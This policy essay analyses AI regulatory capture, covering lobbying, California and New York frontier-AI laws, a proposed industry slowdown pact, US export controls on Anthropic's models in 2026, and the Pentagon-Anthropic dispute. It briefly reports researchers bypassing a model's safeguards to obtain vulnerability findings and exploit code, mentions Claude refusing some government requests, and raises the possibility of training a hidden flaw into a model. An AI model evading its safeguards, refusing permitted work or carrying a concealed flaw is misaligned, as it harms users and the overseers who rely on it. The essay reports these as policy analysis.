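Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection the researchers had shared among themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three global AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people read each article and marked which of 27 mechanisms of capture it described. They found 249 instances, and 11 articles had none.

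The two readers often disagreed at first. They chose identical labels for 21 articles, partly matching labels for 44 and entirely different labels for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, so another pair might have reached a different total. The total also depended on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 from the researchers' own collection but only two of the 75 from Reuters.

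Birhane and colleagues define capture very broadly. The mechanisms they list include exaggerating what AI can do, sponsoring conferences and disregarding existing laws. A company that trains a model on copied books may violate copyright, but if a court then makes it pay, the company has not captured anyone. They acknowledge that they measured neither the extent of capture nor its causes, which is hard to reconcile with their advice to treat it as an emergency.

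Their record of the arguments people used is more helpful for judging what companies want. They found arguments that served to justify capture in 49 of the articles. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15), followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness. These are all arguments for fewer rules, and none of the 11 recurring arguments supports strict rules that would keep out rivals. However, the list of 27 mechanisms has no entry for companies seeking strict rules to burden competitors, so the people who read the articles for the study could easily have missed this tactic.

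The study also covers what its title calls government complicity. In eight articles, officials adopted the industry's point of view and someone appealed to competitiveness. This could be the epistemic capture that Sunstein described, but ministers also want economic growth for their own reasons. The revolving door came up ten times, and in four of those cases an official owned part of a company while in office. An official with shares in an AI company gains from lenient policy even if the company never asks for it, which is closer to self-interest than to capture.

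### What companies tell regulators and senators

If companies use their superior knowledge to win over regulators, one might expect them to submit more technical evidence than anyone else. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) checked this in 2,664 comments that companies, universities, individuals and others sent to ten US federal agencies about possible AI policies. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

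Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often. Thirty-eight commenters produced 55 per cent of all the citations to a commenter's own material, and only 10 of them were businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

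This is weaker evidence about information asymmetry in general, because a company's main advantage is what it has not published. A developer can describe its own test results without citing anything, or leave out bad ones. Companies can also make their own case in private and leave the formal evidence to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues could not test whether comments changed any rules, because many of the proceedings have not produced a rule.

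*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses the transcripts of six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses and senators both repeatedly expressed the beliefs that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. Leach argues that senators adopted these beliefs from the industry, sometimes dropping a qualification. For example, Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

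The order of events does not always support Leach's argument. She quotes the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia saying that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the scientist at the third. Leach also writes that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, yet her list of the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings puts eight wholly in the industry and two partly. Senators could have picked up these beliefs from newspapers or constituents. A belief that suits the industry can also be true, as the belief in large benefits may well be.

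At the hearing where he proposed a licensing agency, Altman also said, in a remark Leach quotes, that no new law should stop innovation by smaller companies, researchers and developers of open-source models. A company that wanted to keep out newcomers would be unlikely to volunteer that exemption, unless it expected its serious rivals to be too large to qualify.

### Lobbying and election money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels, 77 per cent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year were with the AI industry.

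Such counts show who has access, but they don't distinguish a lobbyist who wants strict licensing from one who wants no rules. The interviews give some idea of what lobbyists wanted. A congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two European experts thought that large companies had more control over these associations than small companies did. A company could therefore support rules in its own name while its trade association opposed them. Wei and colleagues also say that companies that favour regulation in public are often much less supportive in private.

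The technology industry has also sought influence through election funding. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who opposed technology regulation it considered misguided. One interviewee said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any rules for general-purpose AI. In 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped found a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Birhane and colleagues report that it pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies".

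Supporters of AI rules also have rich donors. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the conservative commentator Erick Erickson writes that Dustin Moskovitz, who led an early round of investment in Anthropic, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. Erickson suspects that part-owners of Anthropic are funding a movement to regulate the company because regulation would protect it. But the same donations also fund campaigns for rules that would cost Anthropic money, so their size does not establish the donors' motive.

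Spending is a poor measure of influence. If a legislator drops her AI bill after reading about a large pledge, the donors have influenced her without spending anything, and that influence won't appear in spending records. Donors might also spend millions on a candidate who would have won anyway, in which case the records would suggest a great deal of influence where there was none.

### What companies got from the states

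California offers an easier comparison between what companies wanted and what they got, because its legislature passed two bills on the same subject in successive years. Much of the industry fought the first, SB 1047. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics objected that the bill created new liability for harm done by AI, made developers build in a way to shut their models down, and required cloud computing services to check their customers' identities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts to propose an alternative. A year later he signed SB 53, a much narrower successor.

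SB 53 relies on transparency. Large developers must publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects employees who report dangers. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, much of the law requires practices that major companies already claim to follow. This is close to what the former congressional staffer predicted.

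The law sets no minimum standard for those practices. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could state publicly that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. It could also abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act. As first passed, the bill would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul made her approval conditional on an amendment, and the bill became law in December (dates from IAPP's *The new frontier*). The New Republic describes the result as a replica of California's law. By October 2026 Illinois had a law too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*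 (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

This sequence is the best evidence in AI policy for what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Companies openly opposed the stricter bill, and the laws that followed were closer to what they wanted. It is less clear whether their lobbying caused the change. The experts Newsom consulted recommended transparency. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, attributes his veto to concern that SB 1047 was too broad and not properly based on risk. The federal government has also opposed state AI rules, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, which gave governors a reason to prefer modest laws. And someone who thinks tests of AI models are too crude to write into a statute can regard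 SB 53 as the better law and deny that the change harmed the public.

Even if lobbying weakened the laws, this would probably be weak capture, because the public learns more about what developers do than it would without SB 53, and employees can report dangers more safely. Critics dispute that the law does net good, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports their argument that its requirements could burden developers unduly and hold back innovation. But any company that wanted no state law at all failed to prevent one. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, was the kind of determined sponsor that Wilson thought such laws need.

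SB 53 is a weak barrier to entry, because it covers only developers of the most powerful and expensive models and does not require them to get permission before release. It could still raise costs for small companies indirectly. Brookings suggests that start-ups may find it worthwhile to adopt the same practices because customers and investors will come to expect them. This would resemble how the GDPR drove websites towards Google and Facebook.

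### The dispute over a coordinated slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the leading AI companies slow down together. Outside evaluators would have desks inside the companies to check that they did, and Congress would require transparency and independent audits. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

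A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, a pressure that senior employees of several AI companies described in a joint statement in July. But competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition. Amodei therefore wanted the government to "mediate or at least enable" talks between them. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

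The leading companies in an industry asked the government for permission to compete less and gave safety as the reason, which makes this an unusually direct test of capture theory. In Yandle's terms, the same companies would be both the bootlegger and the Baptist. Within a week, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argued that an agreement to progress more slowly than the companies would under competition reduces the value of their subscriptions. They objected to companies replacing competition with a private agreement. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they did not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also did not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated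 antitrust laws* (2026).

The accusation of capture came from the right and the left. The Alpena News quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, telling the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic could not afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue kept accelerating. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposed another structure for safety talks. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted regulation but did not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

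The four companies did not immediately comment on the lawsuit. Amodei's essay contains part of an answer, since he argued that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom that makes serious harm from AI more likely. Karpf agrees about the race and grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially under a plan from the company that is winning.

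Companies would ask for an antitrust waiver whether they wanted to form a cartel or sincerely wanted to improve safety, so the request alone is little evidence of their motive. A cartel would gain by spending less on competition. Suppose four companies each spend $10 billion a year on a race that leaves their market shares unchanged. If they agree to halve this spending, together they save $20 billion a year, and their subscribers get worse models than they otherwise would.

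The saving lasts only until someone else catches up. Erickson puts the best open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the leaders. If the leaders halved their pace and open-model developers kept theirs, the gap would shrink by half a month every month and close in eight months. A slowdown that binds only the leaders is therefore a bad way to protect an oligopoly. It would work better if the followers depended on copying the leaders, or if a law also slowed the followers.

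This makes Amodei's proposals for Congress more suspicious than the pact itself. Erickson objects that audits favour large companies because they are a fixed cost. He says the essay leaves out liability, which would grow with the harm a company's products cause and would cost Anthropic more. But a law that applied only to the largest models would exempt most start-ups, and leaving out liability is at least as good a sign that a company wants weak rules as that it wants rules that burden smaller rivals.

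Erickson and Sacks also question whether METR, the evaluator that Amodei named, is independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties would be a good reason to choose another evaluator or fund one from taxes, but they are not evidence that METR has been lenient.

The terms of an antitrust waiver would be better evidence of the companies' motives than their request for one. Companies that cared only about safety should accept a narrow waiver, with an official in the room and no discussion of prices or products. The evidence so far is mixed. Amodei offered the government a place as mediator but said it did not have to take part, and the exemption Law360 describes is broad. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). However, existing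 law probably makes it easier to share test results than to agree on a slower pace.

The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". The refusal is some evidence against the claim that industries reliably get the regulation they want, since the request came from four of the most powerful companies in the world. But it also suited every AI company that would rather not slow down. Wei and colleagues warned in 2024 that people in business sometimes accuse others of capture when it serves their own interests. An official who invokes capture to reject a safety measure may be protecting competition or giving a different part of the industry what it wants.

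### Barriers or weaker rules

The record so far fits the prediction of weaker rules better than the prediction of barriers to entry. The laws enacted in California and New York imposed lighter requirements than the bills their legislatures had first passed. Congress did not create the licensing agency that Altman asked for in 2023, and the administration scorned the exemption that companies sought in 2026.

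Some companies may still want barriers to entry, but the industry is divided. A licensing requirement that suited Anthropic or OpenAI would burden Meta, which releases open models, and investors in smaller developers. Blocking a law is easier than passing one in the American system, so companies with opposing aims could produce weak rules even if each would have preferred a barrier of its own design.

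Almost all of this evidence also comes from debates over whether to regulate AI and how strictly. Peltzman noted that an industry's aims can change once a regulator exists. For example, a developer that fought SB 1047 might defend a licensing agency once it held a licence that its rivals lacked.

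## US control over the release of frontier models in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, arguments about how governments would use power over frontier models relied mostly on forecasts and on analogies with banks or aircraft. Then, within a month, the US government caused one developer to withdraw its two most advanced models and persuaded another to postpone a broad launch, although Congress had passed no law requiring a licence to release an AI model.

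### From a voluntary order to export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Officials began to discuss an executive order, and Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, suggested that the government could approve AI models the way it approves medicines.

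President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives present. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the White House called off the ceremony at the last minute because of the president's doubts, his advisers' concerns and opposition from technology executives. The version Trump signed on 2 June gave the government up to 30 days with a model before its release, down from up to 90 in the draft.

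Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and section 3(c) states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

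On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

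The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreigners access without a licence (News Times (2026)). Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that later sued for the government's records, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

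The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters telling companies they need an export licence for a particular activity, such as selling chip-making equipment to certain Chinese customers. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

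The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). These were more than 100 American institutions, according to the blogger Zvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

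### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Also on 26 June, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said that such a process should not become the "long-term default" (RANE (2026)). On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch.

Fable was therefore unavailable for 19 days, and the broad launch of GPT-5.6 was delayed by at least 12. Neither delay was long compared with the executive order's 30-day period, although that period was meant to come before even trusted partners received a model. The critics mainly object to who could impose a delay and by what rules.

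The administration finished its voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. An official acknowledged that the framework was not classified, but said this did not mean the White House would broadcast it to everyone. The White House previewed the framework to a select group of technology companies, according to Semafor.

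Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. The White House science office soon released 132 pages, with nearly everything of interest blacked out (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the AI evaluation framework. In early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

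### Why critics call this licensing

Under de facto licensing, companies need government consent to release a model even though no law requires a licence. When Trump signed the order, Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, argued that its voluntary programme would be involuntary in practice. On 26 June, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right. His main objection was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

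Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had reason to treat a request as a command.

Suppose a company could launch two weeks earlier by refusing a request. The earlier launch is worth $100 million, but refusing carries a 10 per cent risk of an order that would cost the company $2 billion. The expected loss of $200 million exceeds the gain, so the company will comply even if no official mentions a penalty. One export order could therefore make companies more likely to comply with many later requests.

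The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), which favours free markets, praised the order on the day it was signed for rejecting formal licensing. But Wayne Crews also warned, in CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, against favouring selected companies and turning voluntary cooperation into "an unofficial system of AI governance". He wrote this ten days before the export controls. In October, Londono (2026) argued in the libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens free expression.

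In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, noted that developers could apparently release a model over the government's objections, but knew they might face legal and financial retaliation. The term "de facto licensing" refers to the same pressure, though the Brennan Center did not use it.

These critics agree much more about the problem than about the remedy. The Brennan Center wants Congress to consider an independent authority that could license advanced models. Conner would give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Ball prefers private auditors supervised by the government. Their agreement about the problem is good evidence that the complaint is not merely partisan, but most of them still want the state to have some power over frontier AI.

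The term "licensing" also fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic faced a licence requirement for foreign users, while OpenAI received a request. Protect Democracy alleges that officials now apply the secret framework to each new release, but it does so "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they cannot yet prove. Another article in Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. Informal requests are harder to contest, because a company that complies has no official refusal to challenge in court.

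### The models' hacking abilities

Officials had serious reason to worry about these models. Lutnick feared that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use them (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model with stronger safeguards, so anyone who fully bypassed those safeguards would have Mythos's abilities. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have acted similarly.

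The bypass that Amazon found seems to have been much less dangerous. Anthropic reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. Anthropic had an interest in these conclusions, but it named the rival models it had tested, so outsiders with the Amazon report could check the comparison.

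Suppose that a suspension costs Anthropic and its users $500 million, and that a major cyberattack would do $20 billion of damage. The suspension is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than 2.5 percentage points. If attackers could get the same help from older models, the suspension would hardly lower the chance. But on 12 June officials did not have two weeks of test results, and had to allow that the bypass might be worse than it looked. A brief pause while they found out is easy to defend on these grounds.

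The decision to restrict Mythos 5 as well is harder to defend. The bypass concerned Fable's safeguards, but Mythos had fewer safeguards to begin with and was available only to partners using it for defence. Officials may have doubted those partners or feared that the model would leak, but they have not said so publicly. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests, which will probably make Fable less useful to people defending their own systems, as CyberScoop points out.

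The treatment of GPT-5.6 supports the public-interest explanation, because officials worried about hacking ability would likely restrict the next powerful model too, whoever built it.

### Influence by other companies

Amazon, which supplied the information that led to the order, is a rival of Anthropic because it develops its own AI models. *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, from the news digest The Executive Brief (a weak source), says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, contacted senior officials the day before. But Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud service, so the suspension cost Amazon money too. Amazon later helped Anthropic draft a common scale for rating how serious such bypasses are.

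The public should want companies to report dangerous flaws, even in a competitor's product. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, Amazon's tip would count as capture only if Amazon had meant to turn policy away from the public interest. No public evidence shows that Amazon asked for a suspension, let alone one that covered Mythos.

The delay to the executive order is better evidence of industry influence. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had left his post as White House AI adviser in March. The Brennan Center cites media reports that he still played a key role in persuading Trump to postpone the order, and that he dropped his opposition once the review period was cut from 90 days to 30. CSIS thought the episode confirmed that leading technology executives hold "astonishing sway" over the White House. Executives objected and the final order moved towards what they wanted, which is the pattern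 of corrosive capture. But Trump may already have agreed with them, since he had long promised to remove restrictions on AI.

Whatever influence the industry had, it did not protect Anthropic or OpenAI. Companies won a shorter voluntary review, but ten days later Commerce used a power with no fixed time limit. An industry that controlled its regulator would be unlikely to have let it restrict two of the leading developers in two weeks. A few companies may still have captured the regulator at the others' expense, but no company is known to have both sought the two restrictions and gained from them.

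Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the framework's secret rules favour the large companies that have read them, and reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Companies that know the tests can prepare for them, but other developers may not learn what the tests are until their launch is due.

Open-source developers may have been left out for an innocent reason. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering certain models whose code is not public, so it might not apply to open-source developers. The incumbents could also benefit from secrecy without having asked for it, much as Google and Facebook gained from European privacy law.

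### Discretion and suspected retaliation

Officials could use this system for their own benefit without any company's encouragement. The executive order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, and nobody outside the process knows what the framework requires. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving the newest models to its own party's national committee but not to the other party's, or blocking one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He presents these as examples of abuses that secrecy could hide and does not claim that they have happened.

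The James Madison Institute, another free-market group, warned in May that vetting models before release would let an administration extract concessions from developers. This would be a form of rent extraction. While regaining access to its models, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future ones, help from its technical staff and a large allocation of computing power for testing and research. But some of these commitments continued earlier work, and all of them were for public testing and security. They would be stronger evidence of officials' self-interest if they had enriched officials or helped their campaigns.

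Some observers suspected the government of retaliating against Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February. Allies of the administration denied this. Anthropic received a binding order with a threat of prosecution, while OpenAI received a request, which is consistent with retaliation. But Anthropic's Fable was already public and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was not, so officials who feared an immediate danger had more reason to rush in Anthropic's case.

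A fairer comparison is with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, which was also public and could find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic. Commerce is not known to have restricted it. Officials could answer that they were worried about what else Fable users might unlock, and that GPT-5.5 had no equivalent of Mythos behind its safeguards. Commerce also lifted the controls after 19 days, which is evidence against a wish to cripple Anthropic, though that might have been long enough to punish it.

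### Too little capacity

The executive order made the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) one of three agencies responsible for the new testing process. According to the Brennan Center, the administration had already removed a third of CISA's employees, including almost all of its top career officials. CISA also had no Senate-confirmed leader, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The NSA had escaped deep cuts but had lost much of its leadership in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge.

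CAISI had the technical staff for this work, but officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Ball, quoted by Zvi, said CAISI was also under a stop-work order for most of the crisis. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the new safeguards before 30 June, so the order must have had exceptions or ended by then.

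The US government's actions in June may reflect a lack of agreed standards. It helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch and did not stop the release. Three days after the launch, it treated a single report as grounds for withdrawing the model from foreigners. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. Anthropic observed that neither companies nor governments have a common standard for how serious a bypass must be before someone acts.

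However, Commerce issued the order, so the cuts at CISA cannot directly explain it. The administration also chose to make those cuts. Niskanen's model predicts that agencies will grow, but here politicians shrank the relevant agencies while giving them more to do. Lack of capacity would not explain the secrecy since August either. The administration had a good reason to publish nothing while the rules were unfinished, but by then it said it had finished them. It could have published the rules and still kept the classified tests secret, since Protect Democracy did not ask for the tests.

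The events of June are best explained as a response to a real security concern by officials who had little time and no standards to apply. This explanation accounts for the restrictions on both companies without assuming a hidden motive. The refusal to publish the framework fits self-interest or favouritism better, although officials may also want to avoid binding themselves while the technology is changing so fast.

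### The records that would decide

On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives sent Commerce questions whose answers would help distinguish between these explanations. They asked for the legal authority behind the letter to Anthropic, the factual basis for the letter's finding of risk, and an account of the technical evaluation (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the process the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. In testimony, Kessler answered part of this last question.

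The table shows what several kinds of record might contain under each explanation.

| Record | Public interest | Capture by rivals | Official self-interest | Lack of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation from before 12 June | Explains why the bypass was dangerous | Repeats a rival's claims | Finds little danger, but officials act anyway | Missing or badly mistaken |
| Messages between Amazon and officials | Report the flaw and share evidence | Ask for Anthropic's models to come off the market | Show officials looking for a pretext | Show officials unable to judge the report |
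| Internal messages about Anthropic and OpenAI | Apply the same test to both | Discuss which companies would gain | Mention the Pentagon dispute or political loyalty | Show no agreed test |
| The framework and its drafts | Set clear tests for all similar models | Contain terms that favoured companies requested | Leave officials free to refuse without reasons | Leave the main standards undefined |

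Protect Democracy wants the text of the framework, its legal basis, the names of participants and the criteria for access. These would show what the rules are and whom they might favour, but probably not why Lutnick acted on 12 June. Investigators would need the technical evaluation and the messages to learn that, and even a complete set of documents might not record a decisive telephone call.

### What one administration can show

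The events of 2026 show that a government can gain great influence over AI releases within weeks, without a new statute and despite a written promise not to create a licensing system. They leave open how often governments would abuse that influence. The best-documented cases involve three models from two companies in a single month, too few to reveal a pattern of favouritism.

Critics who blame the character of this administration weaken the case against trusting states in general. Conner relies heavily on the administration's record of retaliation, and if that record is unusual, other governments may behave better. A more general argument rests on powers that a different president would inherit, such as a broad export control law and the ability to make requests that companies are afraid to refuse.

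Any judgment of government control also depends on the alternative, which is leaving the decision to companies. Before June, Anthropic chose which partners could use Mythos, although the government had vetoed some of its plans to widen access. Anthropic had commercial reasons to prefer some partners, but it could not stop OpenAI from releasing a competing model, whereas the government could restrict both companies. The government could therefore prevent more damage than Anthropic if it decided wisely, but could also cause more if its decisions were biased.

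The independent authority that the Brennan Center wants could limit a president's discretion. The Supreme Court made this harder in late June when it ruled, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president may dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. The same government power over AI could have different results in a country whose law protects regulators from dismissal.

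## The state as buyer, investor and developer of AI

When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it was also one of the company's customers, and the two had been in court since March. The government also takes a share of Nvidia's chip sales to China, bought about a tenth of Intel in 2025 and has its own AI programme. A government that uses AI, profits from it or builds it may lose something it wants when it imposes a safety limit, whereas a regulator with no stake in AI gives up little.

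### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department still gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

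That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

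Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on two laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
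|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the measures | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin's March injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). In August she found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids. The Pentagon's entire written justification was a four-page memorandum, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat on 2 March. Two days later he emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think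 we are very close here."

The D.C. Circuit saw the same events as a contract dispute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had excluded the company for refusing an essential term, not for its views on regulation. That is hard to reconcile with the government's argument in Judge Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. If that were true, accepting the term would not have removed the risk.

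The Department had a stronger case than its memorandum made. Claude had refused some government requests, and an Anthropic executive had questioned its use in a military operation. Michael also said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called the company in real time to ask. A commander could reasonably object to that condition. The Department's spokesman, quoted by WFMD, said the Department had no interest in mass surveillance, which was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, elected leaders and the law should set the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

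Anthropic had answers to the specific complaints. The best-documented refusals came from a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the company worked with the agency to fix them. Amodei had told the Department that he did not object to the operation. Anthropic also showed that it could not alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it, and no one contradicted its evidence. The company could still train a hidden flaw into the next model, and tests might miss it, but the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

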